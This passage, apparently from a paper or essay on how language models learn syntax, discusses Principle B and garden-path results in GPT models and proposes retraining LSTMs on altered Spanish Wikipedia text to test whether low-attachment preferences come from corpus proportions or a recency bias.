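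The Principle B results don't fit this pattern. The four GPT models responded to the difference between permitted and excluded nouns, and their training text contains a signal that would teach them to do so. The garden-path results don't fit it either, because GPT-2's surprisal rises at the right word.

A tester could check the explanation for Spanish by removing enough low-attachment sentences from Spanish Wikipedia to make high attachment more common, then training new LSTMs on the remaining text. If the new LSTMs preferred high attachment, the proportions in the original text would be enough to explain the failure. If they still preferred low attachment, a recency bias would become a more likely explanation.
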